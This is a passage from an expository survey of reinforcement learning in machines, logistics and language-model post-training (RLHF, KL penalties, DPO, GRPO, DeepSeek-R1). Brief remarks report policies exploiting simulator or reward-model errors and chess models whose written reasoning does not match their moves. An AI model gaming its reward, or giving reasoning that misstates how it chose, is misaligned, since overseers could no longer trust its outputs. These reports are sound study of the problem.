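If the set is finite and the models are clearly different, regret grows only as $\ln n$. This doesn't contradict Simchowitz and Foster, whose proof relies on alternatives that lie ever closer to the true system. For models with $q$ adjustable parameters, including neural networks, regret grows at most as $\sqrt{p\,q\,n}$, which matches the square-root growth for LQR. The average regret per step is therefore at most $\sqrt{pq/n}$, up to a constant factor. For a network with a million parameters and a robot with ten controls, $pq$ is ten million, so this bound becomes small only when $n$ is well above ten million steps.

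The theorem assumes that some candidate describes the system well, that the noise makes the differences between candidates detectable, and that a good policy is available for every candidate. For LQR, the Riccati equation gives this policy, but for a nonlinear model it may be very hard to compute. Muehlebach and colleagues suggest using model predictive control, or running PPO in a simulator of the chosen model. In the second case a model-free algorithm does the planning, and the enormous amount of data it needs comes from the simulator, which takes computing time instead of steps on the real system.

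## Learned policies in machines, warehouses and fleets, 1996 to 2026

For most real machines and businesses, nobody knows the best policy, so researchers can only compare a learned policy with one that it might replace. The comparison can mislead if the older method was badly tuned or had a different objective. Most of the learned policies in this section trained in simulators, where a crash does no damage and weeks of experience can be simulated in minutes, so their success depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

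### Drone racing: a better optimiser or a better objective?

In a drone race, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates as fast as it can. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers on one track:

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest path in advance, which takes hours, and then uses model predictive control (MPC) to follow it on schedule.
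- Contouring control follows a simpler path and decides during the flight how fast to move along it.
- The learned policy is a small neural network, trained by policy gradient without any planned path.

The learned policy's reward at each step is

$$r_k = \|g-p_{k-1}\| - \|g-p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

where $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation. Moving from 10 metres to 9.5 metres from the gate earns 0.5, less a small penalty for turning. A crash costs 10 and finishing earns 10. The rewards for progress add up to roughly the length of the course at any speed, so discounting gives the drone a reason to hurry.

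The team designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone, then tested them on that model with some random variation, in a more realistic simulation, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
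| real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The fastest path uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for correcting errors. Earlier teams avoided crashes by flying more cautiously. Trajectory tracking completed every run at 6.12 seconds a lap when its thrust was limited, and contouring control flew reliably at 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it. The learned policy was 13% faster than the first of these safer versions and 8% faster than the second, which is a more useful comparison than the success rates in the last row.

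Song and colleagues argue that learning won because its objective was better, not because it was better at optimising. To test this, they trained a policy to minimise the same tracking cost as MPC. Its tracking error was larger than MPC's on both simulated drones, so reinforcement learning was the weaker optimiser. They then trained policies for two different objectives with the same learning algorithm, without varying the simulated drone during training. On the realistic model, the policy trained to track a path failed, while the one trained to make progress passed every gate.

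They did not try MPC with the progress reward, because classical methods of optimal control cannot handle its irregular shape. Some newer planners handle it by simulating many random sequences of actions and averaging them, giving more weight to those that score better. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025) describes a controller of this kind that needs no reference path. Reinforcement learning may therefore not keep the advantage of a better objective.

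### How well tuned was the baseline?

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined a simpler task, following a moving target, and found that earlier comparisons had favoured learning. Researchers had trained the policy on the task itself but often tuned the older controller by hand while the drone hovered. They had also often given only the learned policy the target's upcoming path.

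The older method here is a geometric controller, a fixed formula that turns errors in position and orientation into thrust and rotation. The team tuned the controller's eight gains automatically, using the same objective, data and preview of the path as the learned policy. The difference between the two was then small in simulation.

| Vehicle | Measure | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|---|
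| drone | score out of 15 | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| drone | position error | 12 cm | 16 cm |
| drone with an arm | score out of 15 | 13.62 | 13.79 |
| drone with an arm | position error | 12 cm | 14 cm |

The learned policy recovered faster from a large error, but the geometric controller eventually removed the error completely. When the drone had 1.09 seconds to catch a ball, the learned policy caught 100% of the balls and the geometric controller caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%. An engineer choosing between them would therefore need to know how quickly the drone has to respond. The study did not test MPC, so it does not show how well MPC would perform with equally careful tuning.

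### Why training in simulation transfers or fails

Kunapuli and colleagues trained each policy for 200 million steps in about half an hour by simulating 4,096 drones at once. At 50 actions a second, those steps amount to 46 days of flying. This speed makes policy gradients practical despite their inefficiency, but the policy becomes good at flying the simulated drone, which always differs from the real one.

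They trained controllers in simulation with and without the motors' delays and limits, then tested each one with realistic motors. Their most striking result came from the simulator that left out the delays and limits.

| Controller | Score after training without realistic motors | Score after training with them |
|---|---|---|
| learned policy | 2.94 | 13.05 |
| geometric controller | 12.71 | 12.60 |

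This is probably because the network had enough freedom to exploit motors that respond instantly, whereas a formula with eight gains did not. Doyle's controller was similarly vulnerable to a small error in its model of the actuator.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's parameters from one training run to the next. If $\xi$ stands for those parameters and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under them, training maximises the average

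$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

Robust control instead protects against the worst case. Suppose flying faster adds 0.5 to the return but makes 3% of the simulated drones crash, and each crash subtracts 10. Crashes then lower the average return by 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 gained, so training produces the faster policy, while a worst-case design would rule it out.

Randomisation helps only with differences that the simulator can represent. Kunapuli and colleagues tested policies on drones whose mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20%. Policies trained with such variation scored 13.56, and those trained without it scored 13.35. Leaving the motors' behaviour out of the simulation did far more harm.

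Song's policy beat three professional pilots in 2022, but a motion-capture system gave it the drone's almost exact position, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots did. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that used only one camera and its own motion sensors. Its policy, a network with three layers of 64 units, sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained the policy with PPO while varying many of the drone's parameters by up to 50%.

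In April 2025 this drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The published results give no finishing times for the champions in the heats they lost, or for the drone in the final, so these were not close finishes. But the drone was clearly faster, completing the two laps in 16.59 seconds in its semi-final, while the best human time from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14 seconds.

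The simulator predicted real lap times well but not crash rates, because it did not model the vision system's mistakes. The most reliable network succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights, and faster networks were less reliable. Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones, as the champion Minchan Kim did against another team's drone in January 2026. DroneDJ (2026) reports that they were tied 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race. According to Bernama, the same team had recorded the fastest autonomous lap of the event.

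Contact with the ground makes legged robots harder to simulate. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues recorded how the motors of the four-legged robot ANYmal responded to commands, trained a neural network to predict those responses, and added it to the simulator. A policy trained in that simulator ran the robot at 1.5 metres a second, 25% faster than its previous record. *CTBC* (2025) describes later policies that climbed real stairs without vision, and another that learned to walk in 20 minutes of simulated training and worked unchanged on a real robot.

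Model predictive control remains a serious rival to reinforcement learning for legged robots because it needs no training and handles constraints explicitly. But *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) points out that it depends on accurate estimates of the robot's state and hand-designed stepping patterns. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) reports no consensus on which approach suits complex walking tasks, and criticises researchers for choosing the simulator's random variations ad hoc for each task.

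*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control on robots weighing 50 to 120 kg, which developed irregular stepping patterns suited to the situation. The system transferred from simulation to real robots without domain randomisation or further training, though only on flat ground.

Most learned controllers also stop learning once they leave the simulator. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that this limits how well drones can adjust to changing conditions. Adaptive control was meant to solve this problem. General-purpose robots have relied less on reinforcement learning. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder writes that their large models still learn mainly by imitating people and are not yet reliable enough. He predicts that the solution will be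 reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes.

### Plasma and cooling

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Engineers usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, plus a system that estimates the shape in real time. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues replaced these controllers with a single neural network on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network turned magnetic measurements into voltages for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

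The network was trained entirely in a physics simulator, with a reward designed to keep the plasma away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. In one test on the real machine, the average error was about 0.8 cm for the plasma's shape and 0.6% for its current. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The main advantage was easier design, since an engineer could specify a new plasma shape by changing the reward.

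The experiment showed that the network could control the plasma, but not that it did so more accurately than the usual controllers. In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues acknowledged that the network still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional controllers, including a lasting error in the plasma current. Conventional controllers often remove such an error by adding up past errors and correcting until the total stops growing. Tracey's team improved the training, which reduced the lasting error and made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation, and tests on TCV supported these results.

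Nevena Lazic and colleagues (2018) had no detailed simulator of the server floor at a Google data centre, so they learned a model from the real building. For a few hours they varied the fan speeds and the flow of cooling water at random within safe limits, then fitted a linear model to the results and used it for MPC. The system kept temperatures and airflow under control and ran more efficiently than the existing controllers. This agrees with the LQR experiments, in which a fitted model needed far less data than direct policy search.

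Later trials covered cooling systems in other buildings. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, compared with the existing control systems. Unlike the drone and tokamak controllers, these systems had to improve on conventional controllers while the buildings were in use and keep the equipment within its limits.

### Elevators, trucks and ride matching

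Robert Crites and Andrew Barto applied Q-learning to elevators in 1996. Their simulated building had ten floors and four cars, with more than $10^{22}$ states by a conservative estimate. Each car had its own learner, which decided whether to stop at the next floor. All four learners received the same penalty, based on the squares of passengers' waiting times, so one 60-second wait counted as much as four 30-second waits.

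After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, the best learned controller had an average wait of 14.7 seconds when most passengers were travelling down, compared with 21.4 seconds for a conventional method that assigned each car a zone. The strongest competitor, which repeatedly planned ahead much as MPC does, averaged 15.1 seconds, but it used the exact number of people waiting on each floor, information that real elevators don't have. Most of the improvement over the zone method therefore came from better planning and didn't require learning.

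A trucking company has too many states and too many possible actions for Q-learning to keep a value for each. A dispatcher can assign 20 drivers to 20 loads in $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. Hugo Simão, Warren Powell and colleagues (2009) instead estimated what one more driver of a given type would be worth at a given place and time. They added these values to the immediate profit from each assignment and used a linear program to find the best combination without listing them all.

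Their model covered more than 6,000 drivers at Schneider National, then the largest truckload carrier in the United States. They aimed to imitate the performance of the company's skilled dispatchers closely enough to answer questions about the fleet, rather than to outperform them. The model matched the company's operating statistics and estimated the value of 300 types of driver, which could help managers decide whom to hire and where.

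Ride-hailing companies use a similar idea to dispatch cars. They score each possible match by

$$\text{fare} + \gamma V(\text{destination}) - V(\text{present position}),$$

where $V$ estimates a driver's future earnings from a place at a given time. This is the TD error for the trip. Suppose the driver's present position is worth 25 and $\gamma$ is 1. A fare of 20 to a quiet suburb worth 10 scores 5, while a fare of 15 to a busy district worth 30 scores 20. The company then picks the set of matches with the highest total score.

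Xabi Azagirre and colleagues (2024) described how Lyft estimated these values continuously from current trips. Lyft tested the method by switching each market back and forth between the old and new algorithms. Testing it on half the drivers would have been misleading, because both halves compete for the same riders. Lyft estimated that the new algorithm brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, about 1% of its 2021 revenue, and introduced it everywhere in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) notes that the Chinese company DiDi had also applied reinforcement learning to dispatching and won a 2019 prize for operations research in practice.

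### Inventory and the replay of history

Scarf's proof that an $(s,S)$ rule is best assumes that customers wait when stock runs out. If they buy elsewhere instead, the best order depends on the size and timing of every order still on its way. If delivery takes ten weeks and each weekly order can be up to 99 units, there are $100^{10}$ possible combinations of outstanding orders.

Joren Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022) tested an actor-critic method on this problem, on the choice between a cheap, slow supplier and a fast, expensive one, and on a network of warehouses. It matched the best simple rules but did not consistently beat them. Tuning it for the first problem took a lot of time and computing, but the settings then needed little change for the others. A company with a good rule for a standard problem would therefore gain little by replacing it.

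Dhruv Madeka and colleagues (2022) at Amazon studied conditions that such rules handle poorly, including uncertain delivery times, changing prices and demand that is correlated from week to week. They assumed that order size does not affect demand. Under this assumption, the company can use past demand to calculate how any ordering policy would have performed, and can test thousands of policies on the same history without trying them on customers. The method still has to estimate demand for periods when a product was out of stock, because sales then understate it.

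The replay also provides better gradients than REINFORCE. Ignoring delivery delays, stock follows the earlier equation, $x_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ x_t+u_t-w_{t+1}\}$, where $u_t$ is the order and $w_{t+1}$ is demand. If some stock remains at the end of the day, ordering one more unit leaves one more for tomorrow. If the product sells out, the extra unit brings one more sale and leaves tomorrow's stock unchanged. The computer can follow these effects through the whole history and calculate how each weight in the policy affects total profit, without trying random changes to the orders.

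The method beat both model-free learning and standard single-period rules. In a trial on real products, it reduced inventory by about 12% with no significant change in revenue. The Chinese company Alibaba later adopted learned ordering policies for every product on its Tmall platform. In 2025 Yaqi Xie and colleagues reported that such policies were easier to tune and performed better when training kept them close to the form of classical rules.

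### Powell's critique of the MDP

Amazon's method supports Powell's argument against how reinforcement learning researchers describe problems. A table of $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each new stock level for each order, but it does not show that the same customers would have come whatever the company ordered. The equation for $x_{t+1}$ shows this because it separates the outside information $w_{t+1}$ from the decision. A company can therefore replay the past with a different order quantity.

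Powell also wants modellers to list the variables in a state, not just name a set of states. He defines the state as whatever one must know from the past to calculate costs, constraints and what happens next. His main example is a battery connected to a wind farm, the electricity grid and customers. The table shows how the state in this example grows, assuming hourly forecasts for a day.

| Feature of the problem | What the state must include | Numbers in the state |
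|---|---|---|
| basic problem | stored energy, demand, wind power and price | 4 |
| next price depends on the last three | two earlier prices | 6 |
| the operator has to learn how prices behave | three estimates and a 3-by-3 matrix of uncertainty | 18 |
| the operator uses wind forecasts | 24 forecasts | 42 |

Writing "a set of states $S$" covers all four cases but does not help the operator find the missing variables. Powell blames this habit for models that leave out forecasts or beliefs.

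The usual definition of an MDP doesn't include the objective, so it doesn't specify whether rewards during learning count. For Song's simulated drone they don't, since a thousand crashes in training are harmless if the final policy flies well. Lyft has to count them because it learns while serving customers. These different objectives justify different amounts of exploration, even if the states, actions, probabilities and rewards are identical.

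### Four ways to run a battery

Powell sorts all policies into four classes. Suppose the battery holds 1 MWh, and the price is 50 per MWh now and forecast to be 60 in the next hour. If we ignore losses and other customers, each class could lead to a different decision.

| Class | Example of a rule | Energy sold now |
|---|---|---|
| policy function approximation | sell everything if the price is above 45 | 1 MWh |
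| cost function approximation | maximise this hour's income, but keep 0.4 MWh in reserve | 0.6 MWh |
| value function approximation | maximise this hour's income plus $60R-10R^2$, the estimated value of the remaining $R$ MWh | 0.5 MWh |
| direct lookahead | plan the next few hours using the forecasts, then carry out the first step | nothing |

A policy function approximation, such as an $(s,S)$ rule or a trained neural network, maps the state directly to an action. A cost function approximation solves a simple optimisation problem adjusted to allow for the future. Airlines do this when they add spare time to their schedules. In both classes, the designer tunes numbers such as the 45 and the 0.4 by simulating the policy and measuring how much it earns.

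The other two classes, value functions and direct lookahead, estimate the consequences of a decision. Using the value function in the table, the operator sells until one more unit is worth as much in the battery as on the market. This is Massé's rule for releasing water from a reservoir. Direct lookahead includes model predictive control (MPC).

The classes can be combined. A cautious operator might plan ahead but multiply price forecasts by 0.8, so that the forecast of 60 counts as 48 and the operator sells everything now. Powell describes a policy that multiplies wind forecasts by tuned factors. He reports that he and Stephan Meisel (2016) could make any of the four classes, or a combination, work best on an energy problem by choosing suitable data. For example, reliable forecasts favour lookahead, while a simple threshold may be enough when prices are unpredictable.

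### Are the classes universal?

Powell acknowledges that reinforcement learning researchers already use all four classes, and he finds each of them in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook. Policy gradients train policy functions, Q-learning estimates values, and tree search looks ahead. Some bandit methods are cost function approximations because they add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward and then pick the option with the highest total.

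*The communities of sequential decision problems*, a page on Powell's website, describes how "reinforcement learning" went from naming a group of algorithms to naming a problem. His criticism is therefore more about how researchers write their models than which methods they use.

Powell claims that every policy belongs to one of the four classes or combines several. This is hard to refute because his definitions are so broad. Any rule that picks an action without solving an optimisation problem counts as a policy function, and even the best possible policy could be written as one, in the form of a giant table. AlphaZero fits as a combination of lookahead, learned values and an exploration bonus. Thompson sampling fits less neatly, since it maximises a reward drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, but one can call that an adjusted cost.

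The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a theory. It might prompt an engineer to try a threshold or a planner before spending months training a neural network. But it classifies policies by how they choose actions, not by how or for what purpose they were trained. It therefore puts the two drone policies that Song and colleagues trained with different objectives in the same class, policy functions, even though one passed every gate on the realistic model and the other failed.

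## Reinforcement learning for language models, 2017 to 2026

In Powell's scheme, a language model is a policy function. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing. Then, in post-training, they often use reinforcement learning to change those probabilities so that the model's answers earn more reward.

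### Text as the state

| Term | For a language model |
|---|---|
| state | the text so far, including the user's prompt and any results from tools |
| action | the next token, or a call to a tool such as a search engine |
| transition | adding the token, or the tool's result, to the text |
| policy | the model's probabilities for the next token |
| reward | often a single number after the last token |
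| discount factor | usually 1, because every answer ends |

When a language model has no tools, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so nobody has to estimate transition probabilities. The difficulty is the number of possible answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which can continue a text by 24 tokens in about $10^{113}$ ways.

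When an agent uses tools, the text may not fully describe the state. If the agent edits a file and another program then changes it, the text does not show the second change. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, note that many environments involving language, memory or tools violate the Markov assumption.

One can also treat a whole answer as a single action. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call their set-up a bandit environment because each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. This simplifies the mathematics, but the training algorithm still adjusts the probability of each token.

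### Rewards from human comparisons

Few people could write a formula for a good summary, but most can say which of two summaries is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgements into a reward for simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, predicted a reward for each step. If the predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ for one clip and $R_2$ for the other, the assumed probability that the person prefers the first is

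$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a single mistake could not make the network predict extreme rewards.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. On standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than a standard learning method that used the game's score. People tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking another car, so their choices also rewarded partial progress.

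The feedback had to continue during training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used PPO to train the language model to maximise the reward model's score.

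The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this improvement, because training the model to imitate the contractors' answers had already improved it considerably. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the reward model is a compromise between their differing preferences.

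### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Ziegler and colleagues combined a reward model with a penalty that other researchers had already used for language. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$ to a given prompt. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in Lai and Robbins's bound for bandits. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ moves away. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

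The penalty keeps the model's answers varied and close to those for which the reward model is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since they had asked people to judge only its style. In some experiments they set a target for the divergence and used a proportional controller to reach it. The controller changed $\beta$ by up to 2% at each update, raising it if the divergence was above the target and lowering it if the divergence was below.

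The best policy has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

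The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second subtracts $\beta$ times another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer to a question 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer, initially 1 to 99, by $e^{1/\beta}$.

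| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

If several answers are correct, they keep their original proportions. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy therefore gives the same distribution as drawing answers from the starting model until one passes. Drawing repeatedly from the starting model would take 100 draws on average, whereas the trained model would need only one.

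Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same top-scoring answer is optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They prefer to treat the formula as Bayesian inference, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. They support this view by arguing that maximising reward without the penalty damages language models, while some methods that reduce a divergence without maximising any reward work well.

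The formula also allows training without a separate reward model. Since $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when one compares two answers, so the difference in their rewards depends only on the ratios $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore adjusts the policy directly until these ratios predict people's choices. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as PPO and was much simpler. But the basic method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which may contain little evidence about the answers the changed policy will give, a problem similar to the one that made the Pong agent fail.

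### The same formula in control

Control theorists already had a similar result. In the problems that Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2006, a system has passive dynamics, which describe how it behaves without control. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a cost equal to their KL divergence from the passive dynamics. For a language model, the passive dynamics are the starting policy.

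This cost makes the Bellman equation linear. Let $z(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the starting model might finish the text $s$. If $s'$ is $s$ plus one token, then

$$z(s) = \sum_{s'} \pi_0(s' \mid s)\,z(s'), \qquad \pi^*(s' \mid s) = \pi_0(s' \mid s)\,\frac{z(s')}{z(s)}.$$

The first equation contains no maximum, so $z$ is easier to compute than an ordinary value function. The second equation shows how a reward at the end affects earlier tokens. Suppose the starting model begins its answer with word A or word B equally often, and reaches the right answer 2% of the time after A but never after B. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z$ is about 441 after A and 1 after B, so the best policy begins with A 99.8% of the time.

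*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole sequences of an agent's states. However, if a tool returns random results, the agent can choose how often to use it but can't change the odds of a good result on each use. The formula would increase the probability of lucky results as well as good decisions, so it may describe behaviour that no policy can produce. Korbak's case for dropping the language of reinforcement learning is therefore strongest for single answers and weaker for agents in unpredictable environments.

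### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can compare the result of a mathematical problem with the known solution, or run code on a set of tests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, suits such rewards. For each question, the model writes a group of answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

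GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a critic. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a group of eight with two correct answers has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
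|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a question it always or never answers correctly. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any useless steps in it, as a win did in MENACE.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the language model could exploit their errors. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

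On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although the team did not directly reward these behaviours. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

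The KL penalty constrained R1-Zero only weakly, because its coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001 and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps. The stronger restriction was that the model could learn only from answers it produced. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups of 16, and an answer with a probability of one in a million almost never appears.

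### New abilities or sharper old ones?

This restriction raises the question of whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Researchers often compare pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training, and afterwards always solves one and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but its average pass@16 falls from 56% to 50%.

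Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, summarise the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new reasoning skills. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that it mainly amplifies existing patterns of reasoning, which raises pass@1 but sometimes lowers pass@$k$ for large $k$. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that it combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues (2025) argued that the result depends on the problem.

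This is hard to settle with ordinary language models, because nobody knows exactly what they learned from their pretraining text. Shen and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to play chess. The models learned first from human games, then from examples of written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. The team tracked the probability of the correct move in each puzzle.

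On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first, which helps explain why pass@1 improved more consistently than pass@16.

This is good evidence against the view that training only sharpens what the model already prefers. It is weaker evidence for entirely new abilities, since a move with a 4% probability is unlikely but still possible. The models also learned to consider more moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions longer than five moves.

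A model can also choose better moves without explaining them better. Another chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that models first trained to name the best move directly became the strongest players after reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning was consistent with their moves.

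Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They fitted the success rate $R$ on puzzles of medium difficulty with

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error after pretraining, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the computing spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$ adds $g$ to the success rate, and $g$ is larger for models with more pretraining. Better pretraining therefore gives a model both a higher level and a faster rise.

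According to this formula, the best share of computing for reinforcement learning in small chess models grows from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The straight-line relationship broke down on puzzles that the models could nearly always solve. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pretraining, but Shen and colleagues did not work out the best split for it.

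Other researchers have also found that the starting point matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could not supply missing basic skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. In 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest two-step reasoning began to appear only after a trillion tokens. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, found that adding reasoning examples early in pretraining improved results after reinforcement learning.

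### Long tasks

By late 2026, agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent reads files, runs commands and responds to the results, so it faces a full sequential decision problem.

On long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish improving an existing ability from gaining a new one. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task in about 60% of attempts. The model can now do a task it almost never finished before, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

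Learning from the final result alone becomes harder as tasks get longer. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the agent succeeds 1% of the time, while one attempt may contain tens of thousands of tokens. Rewards for completed stages can help, but they have the usual risks of reward shaping.

### Should learning stop when training ends?

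Most language models stop learning after release. They can use information in the text they are processing, but their weights stay fixed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI agents should learn mainly from what they experience as they act, rather than from data people gathered in advance. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers reinforcement learning "basic AI".

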